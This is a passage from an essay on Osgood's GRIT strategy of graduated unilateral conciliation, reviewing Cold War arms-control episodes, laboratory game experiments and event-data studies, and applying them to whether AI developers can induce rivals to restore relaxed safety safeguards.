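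The most persistent of these initiatives was the nuclear test halt, which Gorbachev announced on 29 July 1985 and extended several times over the following year. In February 1986 he indicated that he would accept inspections on Soviet territory to verify a ban, which removed one of the objections that had caused earlier talks to fail. The United States kept testing throughout, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, after about eighteen months.

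Scholars disagree about whether this was GRIT. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, who studied superpower behaviour statistically, described Gorbachev's policy as a "super-version" of it. The political scientist Alexander George thought the test halt had too many conditions attached. There is evidence for both views. In March 1986 Gorbachev made the halt conditional, saying it would last until the next American test. American tests continued, but he still extended the halt in May and again in August, and it lasted a year and a half in all.

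The Reagan administration did not reciprocate the halt, because it wanted to keep testing its weapons. The halt also created some of the ill feeling it was meant to remove, as Soviet leaders began to accuse the administration of inflexibility. Osgood's comparison to pounding a nail does not work well when the other side has a strong military reason to refuse.

The Soviet Union also halted tests of anti-satellite weapons. In 1983 Yuri Andropov, one of Gorbachev's predecessors, promised a group of visiting American senators that the Soviet Union would not be the first to put such weapons into space. Gorbachev continued the halt and asked the United States to respond. The Reagan administration responded with a test in 1985. Although the halt had not persuaded the president, it did persuade Congress, which in 1986 cut off money for American tests against objects in space on condition that the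 Soviet Union kept refraining. Congress renewed the restriction in one form or another until 1995.

Gorbachev took his largest unilateral step on 7 December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever happened in the coming talks on conventional forces. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and cut its forces there by 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks. Bunn and Holloway note that these withdrawals went beyond the boldest proposal NATO had made in fourteen years of fruitless negotiation. The chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff said that, if Gorbachev carried them out, the threat of a surprise conventional attack on Western Europe would in practice disappear.

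Western analysts disagreed about how to respond. Thomson (1989), in *Implications of the Gorbachev Force Cuts*, testified to a Senate subcommittee that an arms control agreement along NATO's lines now seemed possible. Eisenstein (1989), in *Arms control and disarmament*, warned against trusting the Soviet Union's stated intentions and worried that the cuts would lead to calls for removing nuclear weapons from Europe.

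NATO responded with smaller steps. In May 1989 it offered to negotiate limits on combat aircraft and helicopters, which it had refused to discuss. It gave up a new short-range nuclear missile intended for Germany. In July 1990 it declared that it would use nuclear weapons only as a last resort, and in November the two alliances signed a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. By then the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen, so we cannot tell how much further the exchange would have gone by itself.

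Many Soviet officers thought Gorbachev had received far too little in return for his concessions. Defence Minister Yazov and others complained that NATO would not discuss naval forces, where the United States was furthest ahead. Gorbachev had not followed Osgood's advice to take larger steps only as the other side reciprocated, and he lost support at home as a result. Many of those who thought he had given away too much supported the attempted coup of August 1991.

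Richard Bitzinger's RAND study *Gorbachev and GRIT* examines whether arms control in these years succeeded because of unilateral actions or in spite of them. The evidence is mixed. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles came out of formal talks in which both sides gave up weapons, while the long test halt produced nothing comparable. But fourteen years of formal talks on conventional forces had failed before Gorbachev announced his troop cuts, and an agreement followed in less than two. That agreement defined the categories of weapons, set the numbers against which to measure later reductions and gave each side the right to inspect the other, none of which his announcement could do. For conventional forces, arms control seems to have succeeded because of unilateral action, though the cuts needed the negotiation to make them last.

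### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after the coup failed, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home nearly all its tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. They included artillery shells, warheads for short-range missiles, and weapons on surface ships. More than 3,000 would be dismantled and over 1,000 stored. Bush also took long-range bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. A case study by Koch (2012) describes crews at a base in North Dakota taxiing their B-1 bombers away from the alert area the next morning. By the end of that day, the United States had no bombers on alert for the first time in over thirty years.

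Gorbachev replied on 5 October and went further. He promised to withdraw more than 10,000 weapons and to take about 500 long-range missiles off alert. He also said the Soviet Union would cut its strategic warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 permitted by the START treaty the two countries had signed in July. Bush announced more steps on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin answered the next day. These exchanges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

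NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, estimates that the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service, the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) points out that the American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, faster than in any other period. No treaty had achieved comparable cuts, partly because a president can withdraw weapons on his own authority but needs the Senate's consent for a treaty.

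Bush did not demand an equivalent reply. According to Koch, only two of his proposals required reciprocity, one for a dialogue and one for a formal agreement, which became the START II treaty. But Osgood's plan called for a small opening step, and Bush opened with one of the largest in the history of arms control. He could do so because six years of summits had already built much of the trust that Osgood wanted small steps to build.

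Later evidence suggests that the two governments barely consulted beforehand, although Bunn and Holloway had found it hard to believe that they hadn't. Koch reports that Moscow and close American allies learned of the plan only hours before the speech, and only at the highest level. The National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. Nuclear Pullback in 1991 Matched by Rapid Soviet Cuts* (2016) introduces transcripts that include the telephone call in which Bush told Gorbachev what was coming. But the initiatives took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, so Bush had good reason to expect a warm reception.

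Both leaders also wanted to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, a motive that had little to do with easing tension. The coup had raised doubts about who controlled the weapons, and thousands of them were scattered across republics that might soon be independent. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* reported at the time that this fear had led the administration to reconsider ideas that experts had discussed for years. Moscow was already bringing tactical weapons back to Russia when Bush spoke, and his step gave Gorbachev political cover to do more quickly what he badly needed to do. This was a good use of a unilateral initiative, but an easy test of one, because Gorbachev already had a strong reason to reciprocate.

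The initiatives were also hard to verify. The two governments never agreed on how to carry them out or how to prove that they had. In November 1991 the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's pledges covered almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads but doubted that he could fulfil them, according to an extract from its assessment reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. Some of the missiles that he took off alert had already been out of action, according to a declassified American analysis posted by The Black Vault. In 1998 Bunn and Holloway cited reports that each country was dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year, but they could not cite an agreed way of counting them.

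When George W. Bush proposed in 2000 to cut long-range weapons in the same informal way, a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2000) objected that nobody had set standards for how Russia should carry out the earlier cuts. Relying on the other side's word becomes less satisfactory as the steps get larger, because a country can live with uncertainty about old artillery shells more easily than about missiles that can reach its cities.

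### Did pressure bring the Soviet concessions?

Many Western writers think the Soviet Union made concessions because the West was strong and the Soviet economy was weak, and that conciliation had little to do with it.

Medium-range missiles are their best example. The Soviet Union had deployed a new missile, the SS-20, that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1983, NATO began deploying American missiles in response, despite huge protests. The historian Kieninger writes that George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, believed a build-up had to come before a treaty because Moscow would not otherwise reduce its SS-20s. According to a Brookings analysis (2016), NATO also could not have succeeded in negotiations without making clear that it would deploy. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate the entire class of missile.

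The argument also rests on economic strain. Nogee, in *Gorbachev's Arms Control Strategy*, written while Gorbachev was in power, thought that the Soviet leader needed an arms agreement for his domestic reforms and would make genuine concessions to get one. Condoleezza Rice, a Soviet specialist who later became secretary of state, argued that he had few options from the start and tried to present his weakness as a strength. On this view, his troop cuts were a retreat that he presented as an initiative.

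The timing does not fit this account very well. The Soviets' immediate response to NATO's deployment in 1983 was to walk out of the talks. Their policy changed in 1985, when Gorbachev took power, and a statistical comparison by Schneider and colleagues found that his rise mattered more than either American pressure or his own unilateral steps. The Soviet economy had been in trouble under his predecessors too. Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* notes that in the early 1980s those predecessors publicly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war, but kept building weapons to match and if possible overtake the United States. A different leader in 1985 might have answered the same pressure by tightening discipline at home and holding on to Soviet positions abroad. The Gorbachev Foundation's *Reagan, Bush, and Gorbachev* reports that Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and historian, went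 further and argued that Western pressure had prolonged the Cold War.

Pressure probably narrowed Gorbachev's choices, and the missile treaty is hard to explain without it. This counts against Osgood's view that threats undermine promises, because Shultz threatened to deploy missiles while offering to negotiate, and eventually got the treaty. Osgood had not recommended adding missiles in order to bargain them away.

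However, Osgood's theory concerns how a conciliatory step affects the side that receives it, while the dispute is partly about why the first side took the step. If poverty alone drove Gorbachev to cut his army, that would explain his decision, but not why NATO then offered limits on aircraft that it had refused to discuss before. The objection applies more directly to the exchanges that Washington began, in 1963 and 1991, because the Soviet Union was then the one responding, and any other reason it had to reduce arms could explain its response instead of the American initiative. The objection is strongest for 1991, when Moscow needed to bring its weapons home anyway.

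People disagree about how much friendly steps mattered because they disagree about what kind of conflict the Cold War was. *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998) sets out the view that it was a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures convinced the other of its hostility. If so, a convincing friendly step can change a great deal. If the Soviet Union was instead an expanding power that ran out of money, the friendly steps were incidental. The National Security Archive's *The Last Superpower Summits* (2017) supports the first view to some extent. It argues that the meetings between 1985 and 1991 greatly reduced both sides' sense of threat, but that old preconceptions still made them miss reductions they could have had.

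### Which steps got an answer?

These cases cannot show how often GRIT succeeds. Historians remember them because they were important, while small gestures that nobody answered tend to drop out of the record. Leaders also choose when to act. If they mostly act when they have private signs that the other side is likely to respond, their steps will succeed more often than the same steps would at other times. The cases also influenced one another. Bunn and Holloway suggest that the exchanges after the missile crisis, and the failure of an earlier series of Soviet troop cuts, may have helped convince younger Soviet officials that they could end the Cold War by destroying the West's image of the Soviet Union as an enemy.

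| First step | Unconditional? | Did the steps grow? | Could the rival check? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | No | No | Largely | The United States matched it until 1961 |
| Kennedy's test halt, 1963 | No | Yes, for a summer | Yes, in the atmosphere | Matching restraint, further steps and a treaty |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | No | Poorly | A treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
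| Soviet test halt, 1985 | In practice, for 18 months | No | Largely | None from the US government |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Largely | Smaller Western steps and a treaty |
| American tactical weapons, 1991 | Mostly | Yes, in 1992 | Poorly | The Soviet Union matched and exceeded it |

The best and worst results in the table both include unconditional steps, so whether a step was unconditional cannot explain the difference. Comparing similar steps by the same country is more informative.

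Between 1953 and 1961 Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men, roughly four times as many as Gorbachev promised to cut in 1988, but he got no cooperative response. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda, saying that economic conditions had forced them on Moscow and that they hardly mattered in an age of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev made the cuts easier to dismiss by boasting about his missiles and telling the West that communism would bury it. He also had little private contact with the Americans, who had rejected Soviet attempts to set up a regular secret channel. In 1961, after Kennedy had asked for more missiles and called up reserves over Berlin, Khrushchev abandoned his latest round of cuts.

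Economic strain led both leaders to make cuts, and Western governments could have dismissed Gorbachev's for the same reason. They did not, probably because his actions had matched his words for three years, he had just signed a missile treaty, and he was removing the tank divisions that NATO feared most. This supports Osgood's rules about sincerity and clear steps. It gives less support to the idea that a rival will respond to the size of a step alone.

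In October 1991 Gorbachev announced a second halt to Soviet nuclear tests, to last a year, and Yeltsin extended it. This time Congress passed a law in 1992 that restricted American tests and set a date for ending them. President Clinton then concluded that American weapons were safe and reliable without further tests, and the United States held none after 1992. China and France stopped testing in 1996. The Soviet offer was much the same as in 1985, but the United States no longer thought it needed to test.

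Contact beforehand also seems to help. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded all the successful conditional steps taken in the 1960s after the missile crisis. Such talks overcome the inertia of the rival's bureaucracy and reduce the initiator's uncertainty about the reply. They also make GRIT harder to distinguish from ordinary negotiation, and a defender of Osgood could fairly say that his strategy is for rivals who can't yet talk like that. But Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's first test halt, two of the clearest attempts to act despite real hostility, were also the clearest failures.

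Leaders mostly preferred to attach conditions, probably because a president who says "only if they do it too" can answer his critics at home. Gorbachev gave up that protection in 1988 with unconditional troop cuts, which Bunn and Holloway judge had more important long-term results than any other step they studied. Because the cuts hurt him politically in Moscow, they also advise future leaders to talk to the rival first and perhaps to make their steps conditional.

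## What do experiments and records of state behaviour show?

Several psychologists have tested GRIT in small-scale experiments by giving some people a conciliatory opponent and others a different one. Historians can't make this kind of comparison for 1963 because they can't observe what would have happened without Kennedy's speech. Political scientists have converted thousands of news reports about governments into numerical data and searched it for reciprocity. This data also includes small gestures that histories leave out.

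### Conciliatory opponents in the laboratory

In most of the experiments, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for points. In tests of GRIT, their opponent was usually simulated and followed a script, which the experimenter could change to see whether people cooperated more.

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick reported one of the first tests of GRIT in *Inducing Trust* (1968). Pilisuk used games that imitate an arms race, in which players choose how far to disarm rather than just whether to cooperate. In an early version played by 64 pairs of male students, some pairs became "Doves", others became "Hawks", and a few ended up in between. *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) added options to request an inspection of the other side's weapons and to launch a surprise attack. Some people played against a script that matched their moves, and others against a conciliatory one. Both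 scripts moved people markedly towards disarmament. This supports GRIT only weakly, because matching also worked and is less risky than conciliation.

People who played against each other behaved worse. Some used the inspections to deceive, and some attacked out of fear when they had almost no chance of winning.

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested GRIT in a long series of experiments. In one, reported in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), 48 women and 48 men played three blocks of ten rounds against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first block and always in the last. In the middle block, the control group's opponent went on cooperating half the time, while the GRIT opponent announced a conciliatory strategy and carried it out, with some retaliation. Lindskold also varied whether people chose before, after or at the same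 time as the opponent. The results supported his prediction that GRIT would produce more cooperation in all three cases, even when people chose second and could easily exploit a friendly move. The people who chose second were in much the same position as a company that watches a rival restore a safeguard and then decides what to do.

The comparison favours GRIT, though, because an opponent that cooperates half the time whatever you do gives you little reason to cooperate. The GRIT script also changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the announcements. With only two possible moves, the steps couldn't get larger, so Lindskold tested an announced policy of cooperation, which is only part of what Osgood proposed.

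*Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) describes a less encouraging experiment by Wilson (1971), in which teams of two male students played against a script that most of them believed was another team. One script was tit for tat, and another answered each hostile move with two. Two conciliatory scripts followed tit for tat but never made more than two or three hostile moves in a row. Wilson expected these to do best, since one side has to break a run of mutual hostility. But tit for tat drew the most cooperation, and even the script that retaliated twice did better than the conciliatory ones. The scripts apparently consisted of moves alone, without anything like Osgood's announcements, so students could easily have taken a friendly move for weakness.

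### Announcements, firmness and power

Lindskold and Finch (1981) and Lindskold, Han and Betz (1986) found that people reciprocated friendly moves more when the opponent explained them as an attempt to bring about mutual cooperation.

In a trust game run by the economist Feltovich, an investor decides whether to hand over money to an allocator, who can share the returns or keep them all. A message from the allocator beforehand had little effect. Cooperation rose substantially when the investor could see what the allocator had done the previous time. This seems to conflict with Lindskold's results, but the two are compatible if an announcement mainly helps people interpret the act that follows. The opponents in Lindskold's experiments announced a policy and then visibly carried it out, whereas an allocator could send a friendly message and keep the money. A developer should therefore expect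 an announcement to have little effect until it has acted on it.

The evidence on consistency also supports Osgood. Esser and Komorita (1975) found that bargainers conceded more to an opponent who answered every concession than to one who conceded the same total amount irregularly. Several prisoner's dilemma experiments suggest that rewarding cooperation every time is more important than punishing every hostile move.

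Some punishment still seems necessary. Bixenstine and Gaebelein (1971) used a script that retaliated 60 per cent of the time after the first hostile move, 80 per cent after the second and always after the third. It was equally slow to resume cooperation. People cooperated more with this script than with immediate tit for tat, probably because they could correct an occasional mistake. When the script was slow to retaliate but quick to forgive, people learned to exploit it, make one friendly move and then exploit it again. In a thesis, Santa Barbara (1972) analysed pairs of real players in a range of games and found that those who reached high levels of cooperation combined friendly signals with firmness, a strategy Santa Barbara calls cautious trust.

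Lindskold and colleagues (1976) tested conciliation after a fight. Participants first penalised an opponent, who retaliated with a smaller, equal or larger penalty, or not at all. The opponent then began making honest promises to cooperate. People who had received an equal penalty cooperated more at first than those who had received a smaller or larger one. This advantage soon disappeared, presumably because the opponent kept cooperating even when participants exploited it. Not retaliating at all worked about as well as retaliating equally. This suggests that an initiator doesn't need to begin by proving its toughness, but does need to respond if a rival exploits its conciliatory steps.

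Osgood's rule about continuing conciliatory steps when the other side doesn't reciprocate therefore has less support than his rules about announcing steps and carrying them out. The laboratory version of GRIT was also somewhat tougher than Osgood's, because it included "some retaliation" rather than only continuing with steps of the same size, though Osgood did allow a country to defend itself.

Power matters too, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Lindskold and Bennett (1973) and other experimenters found that people reciprocated most when the conciliatory side was stronger than they were, less when the two were equal, and least when it was weaker. A strong player doesn't need to be nice, so its friendly moves look sincere, and people know they can't exploit it. But Lawler (1992), in *Power Processes in Bargaining*, argues that unequal power leads to more hostile tactics and fewer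 conciliatory ones. Both claims may be true, because a large gap in power could make conciliation rarer but more effective when the stronger side tries it. If so, a step by the leading developer should persuade its rivals more than the same step by one that has fallen behind, which people might suspect of presenting its delays as deliberate restraint.

Pruitt (1968) found that people reciprocated generosity more fully when the giver had given up more, so an initiator that limits its risk may also get less in return.

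The responder's aims can matter more than any of this. Kuhlman and Marshello (1975) distinguished three types of people: those who mainly wanted a high score for themselves, those who cared about both scores, and those who wanted to beat the other player. Tit for tat worked best on the first type. The second, cooperative type responded better to an opponent who always cooperated, because tit for tat overreacted to their occasional lapses. The third, competitive type didn't respond well to tit for tat, probably because mutual cooperation didn't interest them much. In related experiments, people exploited an unconditionally benevolent opponent in most games, except those whose payoffs already inclined them to start by cooperating. These differences resemble the one between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game.

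### Recovering after cooperation collapses

In most of these experiments, the participants had not been hostile to each other for long. Rapoport and Chammah (1965), whose work Crescenzi and colleagues also describe, had 70 pairs play the prisoner's dilemma for 300 rounds. About half of the opening moves were uncooperative, and cooperation then became rarer. After a number of rounds it began to rise again, and players established mutual cooperation without a script or an outside mediator. Cooperation can therefore recover after a collapse, but a few dozen bad rounds, which take minutes in a laboratory, could correspond to years of frontier model releases.

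Economists have studied recovery more directly with the weakest-link game, in which each member of a group chooses how much effort to make. Members bear the cost of their own effort, but everyone's reward depends on the *lowest* effort in the group. The game resembles AI safety if the main danger comes from the least careful developer.

You do best by making a high effort when everyone else does, because slacking would reduce your own reward, and by making none when nobody else makes any. The game is therefore an assurance game with more than two players and several levels of restraint. Groups can get stuck making no effort even though every member would prefer that they all made a high one.

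In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students choose among seven levels of effort. The groups soon fell to the lowest level, while most pairs that stayed together reached the highest.

Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied how groups move from low effort to higher effort. Four people played the employees of a firm, and each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each received 200 points, minus 5 for every hour they worked, plus a bonus for every hour worked by the *least* hard-working member. The bonus was 6 points per hour for the first ten rounds, and most groups ended up with low effort. The experimenters then raised the bonus.

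The payoffs show why the first step is difficult. Suppose everyone is at 0 hours and one person considers moving to 10:

| Bonus per hour | If nobody moves | If one person moves alone, that person gets | If all four move, each gets | How sure the first mover must be that all the others will move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 150 | 210 | 83% |
| 8 | 200 | 150 | 230 | 63% |
| 10 | 200 | 150 | 250 | 50% |
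| 14 | 200 | 150 | 290 | 36% |

The last column applies to a person who cares only about the next round. At the lowest bonus, a first mover risks 50 points to gain 10. Losing 50 points once may still be worthwhile if it persuades the others to move later.

Raising the bonus helped many groups recover, but a large increase helped no more than a small one. When Brandts and Cooper later reduced the bonus, effort hardly fell. A modest, temporary incentive could therefore have a lasting effect, because people mainly needed a reason to believe that the others would raise their effort too. This is encouraging for an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each player would still be tempted to defect once the incentive disappeared.

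In another paper, *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations* (2006), they found that groups recovered more successfully when members could see everyone's effort and not just the lowest. This makes sense, since members who see only the lowest effort can't tell whether three people have raised theirs or none have. In *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs*, Brandts, Cooper and Fatas (2007) gave some members a lower cost of effort than others. The first to raise their effort tended to be those whose cost was the most common in their group, not necessarily those with the lower cost. People may find it easier to follow someone in the same position as themselves.

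In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Weber started with pairs, which coordinate easily, and slowly added people who knew how the group had behaved so far. Some groups grew to twelve and still made a high effort, which groups that started at that size had not done. The newcomers' knowledge of the group's record mattered because it gave them a reason to expect high effort.

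The closest test of Osgood's idea of enlarging the steps is *One Step at a Time* (2020), by Ye, Zheng, Nikolov and Asher. Each member of a group chose whether to contribute a required amount to a project that succeeded only if everybody contributed. The amount was high from the start for some groups, low for several rounds before jumping for others, and gradually increased for the rest. The groups with gradual increases were the most successful at the high level. The researchers think people learn from each small success that the others are likely to contribute again, and so become willing to risk a little more. The groups that jumped had also succeeded at the low level, but they learned less from this about what the others would do when much more was at stake.

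In each of these groups, an experimenter rather than a volunteer started the process by raising the bonus, admitting the new members or setting the required amount, and everyone faced the change together. AI developers don't have an experimenter, although a government or a large customer might be able to play a similar role. A developer acting alone has to take the first step and hope that the others see it as the start of a series.

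### Do governments answer in kind?

To study governments, researchers have coders read news reports, record who did what to whom and when, and score each act for how friendly or hostile it was. Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank, for instance, uses a 15-point scale that runs from two nations voluntarily uniting to full-scale war. Researchers then weight the scores and combine them by month or another period, which gives one series for American behaviour towards the Soviet Union and another for Soviet behaviour towards the United States.

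The next task is to find out whether one series follows the other. A simple version of the test is

S(t) = c + a × S(t − 1) + b × A(t − 1) + error

where S(t) is Soviet friendliness towards the United States in month t, and A(t − 1) is American friendliness in the month before. The number a measures inertia, the tendency of a government to go on doing what it was doing. The number b measures reciprocity. If b is indistinguishable from zero, American behaviour doesn't help to predict Soviet behaviour once we know the Soviet Union's own recent behaviour. Suppose instead that a is 0.5 and b is 0.2. An American gesture worth 10 points would then produce a Soviet response of 2 points the next month, 1 the month after and about 4 in total, if nothing else changed. Actual studies usually include more past months and estimate both countries' equations.

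Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) applied methods of this kind to four decades of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They found that the great powers reciprocated, which they took as evidence that a sustained cooperative initiative could succeed.

Other researchers got different results. In Goldstein and Freeman's summary of earlier work, reproduced by Crescenzi and colleagues, some studies of the three powers found general reciprocity, some found it only between certain states, and four found none. Those four (Ostrom 1977; Hollist 1977; Cusack and Ward 1981; Majeski and Jones 1981) all concerned armaments or military spending. That may not be a coincidence, because a foreign ministry can answer a friendly speech within days, while a military budget depends on last year's budget, factories and domestic politics. For AI developers, a public statement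 of support is like the speech, and months of extra testing are more like the budget. Evidence that rivals respond to each other's statements therefore shouldn't make us too confident that they will match each other's sacrifices, such as extra testing.

Goldstein (1995) studied the United States and China and found strong inertia and only weak reciprocity, with each country returning less than it received. He also argued from a formal model that partial reciprocity works nearly as well as full reciprocity if both sides care enough about the future. But an initiator that expects a full response may mistake a small one for a refusal and give up too soon.

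Ward (1982) found that the superpowers responded in kind to both cooperation and hostility, but that hostile exchanges were more routine and past cooperation had a weaker lasting influence. If the influence of cooperation is weaker, a single friendly act will not achieve much, which supports Osgood's call for a series. Dixon (1986) found that superpowers responded in the same area of policy on some issues and often in a different area on others. This fits Osgood's advice to leave the form of the response open, and it means that an initiator who watches only for an identical step could miss a genuine response.

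A positive b doesn't prove that one side's friendliness caused the other's. Two governments may both become friendlier because they face a common danger or have privately agreed to. If one happens to act a few weeks before the other, the statistics will look like reciprocity. The statistics can also miss real reciprocity, since a government that correctly expects a friendly step may respond before it happens. Laboratory experiments avoid these problems by controlling one player's behaviour, but the situations they study are much simpler than relations between governments.

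### From students and states to companies

Students playing for points in an experiment may cooperate because they would gain so little by exploiting somebody. When economists had people play eight versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, few of the second movers answered cooperation with cooperation in all eight. Second movers reciprocated less often when they could gain more by exploiting the first mover, and also when exploitation would hurt the first mover less. A developer that could take a large share of the market while its rival pauses faces a far bigger temptation than any of these players did.

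Higher stakes don't always reduce cooperation, however. *Rewards of Risky Interdependence in Same- and Cross-Race Interactions* (Knox, 2025), a master's thesis with 1,001 participants, reports more cooperation when people played for real money and could see each other's choices than when choices were hidden and no money was at stake. Because the conditions differed in both respects, visibility may explain much of the difference.

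Some evidence also suggests that laboratory behaviour resembles diplomacy. Langner and Winter, in *The Motivational Basis of Concessions and Compromise*, examined government documents from four crises, two of which ended in war. Concessions tended to accompany language about friendly relations and were rarer alongside language about power. They then had people in a laboratory reply to a diplomatic letter and found the same pattern. The letter's wording, including whether it made a concession, affected the replies. But what people write is several stages removed from what an organisation does. *The social psychology of arms control and reciprocation* (1990) argues that it is difficult to link such small-scale processes to relations among nations. A chief executive may find a rival's gesture convincing and still have to persuade a board, investors and an impatient product team.

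Most of the evidence on GRIT also comes from cases with only two players, whereas there are at least five frontier developers. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the group size in a repeated prisoner's dilemma while holding the main payoffs constant, so that cooperation was no less rational in a larger group. People still cooperated less as the number of players grew, apparently because they were less certain what everyone else would do. This result and the experiments on weakest-link games make it risky to assume that a method that works between two rivals will work among five.

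Players in these games usually know the payoffs and soon learn what the other side did, whereas AI developers must guess how much a delay hurts a rival and whether the rival's announced tests were any good. Axelrod and Keohane (1985) thought that détente between the superpowers collapsed partly because each side wrongly concluded that the other was exploiting its restraint. They expected reciprocity to work better in economic relations than in military ones because economic relations tend to have longer time horizons, steadier stakes, more reliable information and quicker feedback.

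AI developers are companies, but their race has only some of these advantages. Rivals can see a delayed release within weeks, but they may never learn whether a competitor has really improved its security. If recursive self-improvement makes one lead decisive, the stakes will also be far from steady, and the race will look more like the military case. A government normally survives an unanswered concession, but a company may lose enough customers and investors to fail, so a developer probably has to take smaller steps, relative to its resources, than a superpower would.

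## When does a small step persuade a self-interested rival?

When a developer has to keep its steps small, whether they can persuade a rival depends in large part on why the rival dropped its own safeguards.

### Fear and gain

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways in which a conflict can get worse. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security. One threatens the other to make it back down, the other takes the threat as proof of hostility and arms itself, and the first then feels vindicated. In the deterrence model, one side wants to gain at the other's expense. The defender offers concessions to calm the aggressor, which concludes that the defender is weak.

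According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models a government wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply. The notes add that carrots and sticks sometimes both work and sometimes both fail, but often one works while the other makes things worse. A government that misjudges which kind of conflict it is in can therefore do damage with an otherwise sensible policy.

GRIT suits a spiral driven by fear, because the initiator mainly has to change what the rival believes. A self-interested rival may believe the initiator completely and still exploit it.

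Fear can also be justified, though. A second set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes distinguishes spirals driven by misperception from "security dilemma" conflicts, which come from competition for security itself. A friendly gesture can correct a misperception, but a developer that rightly thinks falling behind would ruin it also needs its exposure to be small.

People in the middle of a conflict can rarely tell which kind it is, and historians still argue about the Cold War. In *Introduction*, a tribute to Jervis, Gavin recalls being stunned to realise that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. If Jervis was right, Osgood designed GRIT for a conflict that it only partly fitted. An initiator that doesn't know what its rival wants might still use a small step to find out.

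### What one small step risks

Suppose two developers have relaxed the same safeguard. The invented scores in the table show how much a developer likes each outcome.

| Outcome for the developer | If fear drives it | If gain drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Both restore the safeguard | 4 | 4 |
| It stays relaxed while the other restores | 3 | 6 |
| Both stay relaxed | 2 | 2 |
| It restores alone | 0 | 0 |

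The first column of scores is an assurance game and the second is a prisoner's dilemma. Payoffs are linear in the share of safeguards restored. If both developers restore a tenth of the safeguards they dropped, each developer's payoff rises from 2 to 2.2. If only one does so, its payoff falls to 1.8.

The initiator is the fearful kind and moves first. It believes with probability p that its rival will answer. If it restores everything at once, it gains 2 when the rival answers and loses 2 when the rival doesn't. This is worthwhile if

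2p > 2(1 − p), so p must exceed 1/2.

Now suppose it restores only a tenth and stops if it gets no answer. It risks 0.2. If the rival does answer, the two go on to restore the rest, and the initiator eventually gains the full 2. It therefore needs

2p > 0.2(1 − p), so p must exceed 1/11.

An initiator that sees a one-in-ten chance that its rival will reciprocate should take the small step, but restoring everything would be reckless. A first step of half the full restoration would require the chance of reciprocation, p, to exceed 1/3, and a first step of a quarter would require p to exceed 1/5.

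The small step has this advantage only because it is the first of a series that the initiator can break off. If the initiator restored a tenth and planned nothing more, it would stand to gain or lose 0.2, and p would again have to exceed 1/2, just as it would for a large step.

The calculation overstates the case for GRIT in two ways. First, it ignores the time the series takes. If ten steps take ten release cycles, the developers get only about half of the benefit during those cycles. Second, it assumes the initiator stops after the first unanswered step, whereas Osgood wanted it to persist. After five unanswered steps of a tenth each, the initiator would be losing 1 point in every cycle. For the initiator to accept that risk from the start, p, now the chance of an answer at some point during the five steps, would have to exceed about 1/3. The initiator should also lower its estimate of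 the chance of an answer after each unanswered step. Persistence may be worth this, but it brings back much of the loss that small steps avoid.

A fearful rival has a reason to reciprocate, because once the initiator has restored a tenth of its safeguards, the rival's payoff is 2.2 if it matches the step and 2.1 if it does nothing. The rival only has to believe that the step is real and that the initiator won't reverse it as soon as the rival has committed itself.

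### Nine honest replies

A self-interested rival may also reciprocate. Suppose the initiator restores a tenth of its safeguard in each cycle and the rival copies every step. After nine steps, both score 3.8. If the initiator then restores the last tenth while the rival drops its whole safeguard, the rival scores 6 and the initiator scores 0.

If the rival had merely ignored the tenth step, the initiator would have scored 3.6, a loss of 0.2. Small steps therefore limit the initiator's loss when the rival ignores a step at any stage, but not when the rival reneges, because that loss grows with everything the initiator has restored so far. This illustrates Wheeler's warning about parties who are trustworthy only on small matters.

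The initiator's earlier gains outweigh this loss. Over the nine earlier cycles it scored a total of 9 points more than it would have with no restraint, and it falls 2 below its starting level in the tenth, so it is still 7 ahead. A rival that only pretends to be careful still acts carefully for those nine cycles, which makes everybody safer.

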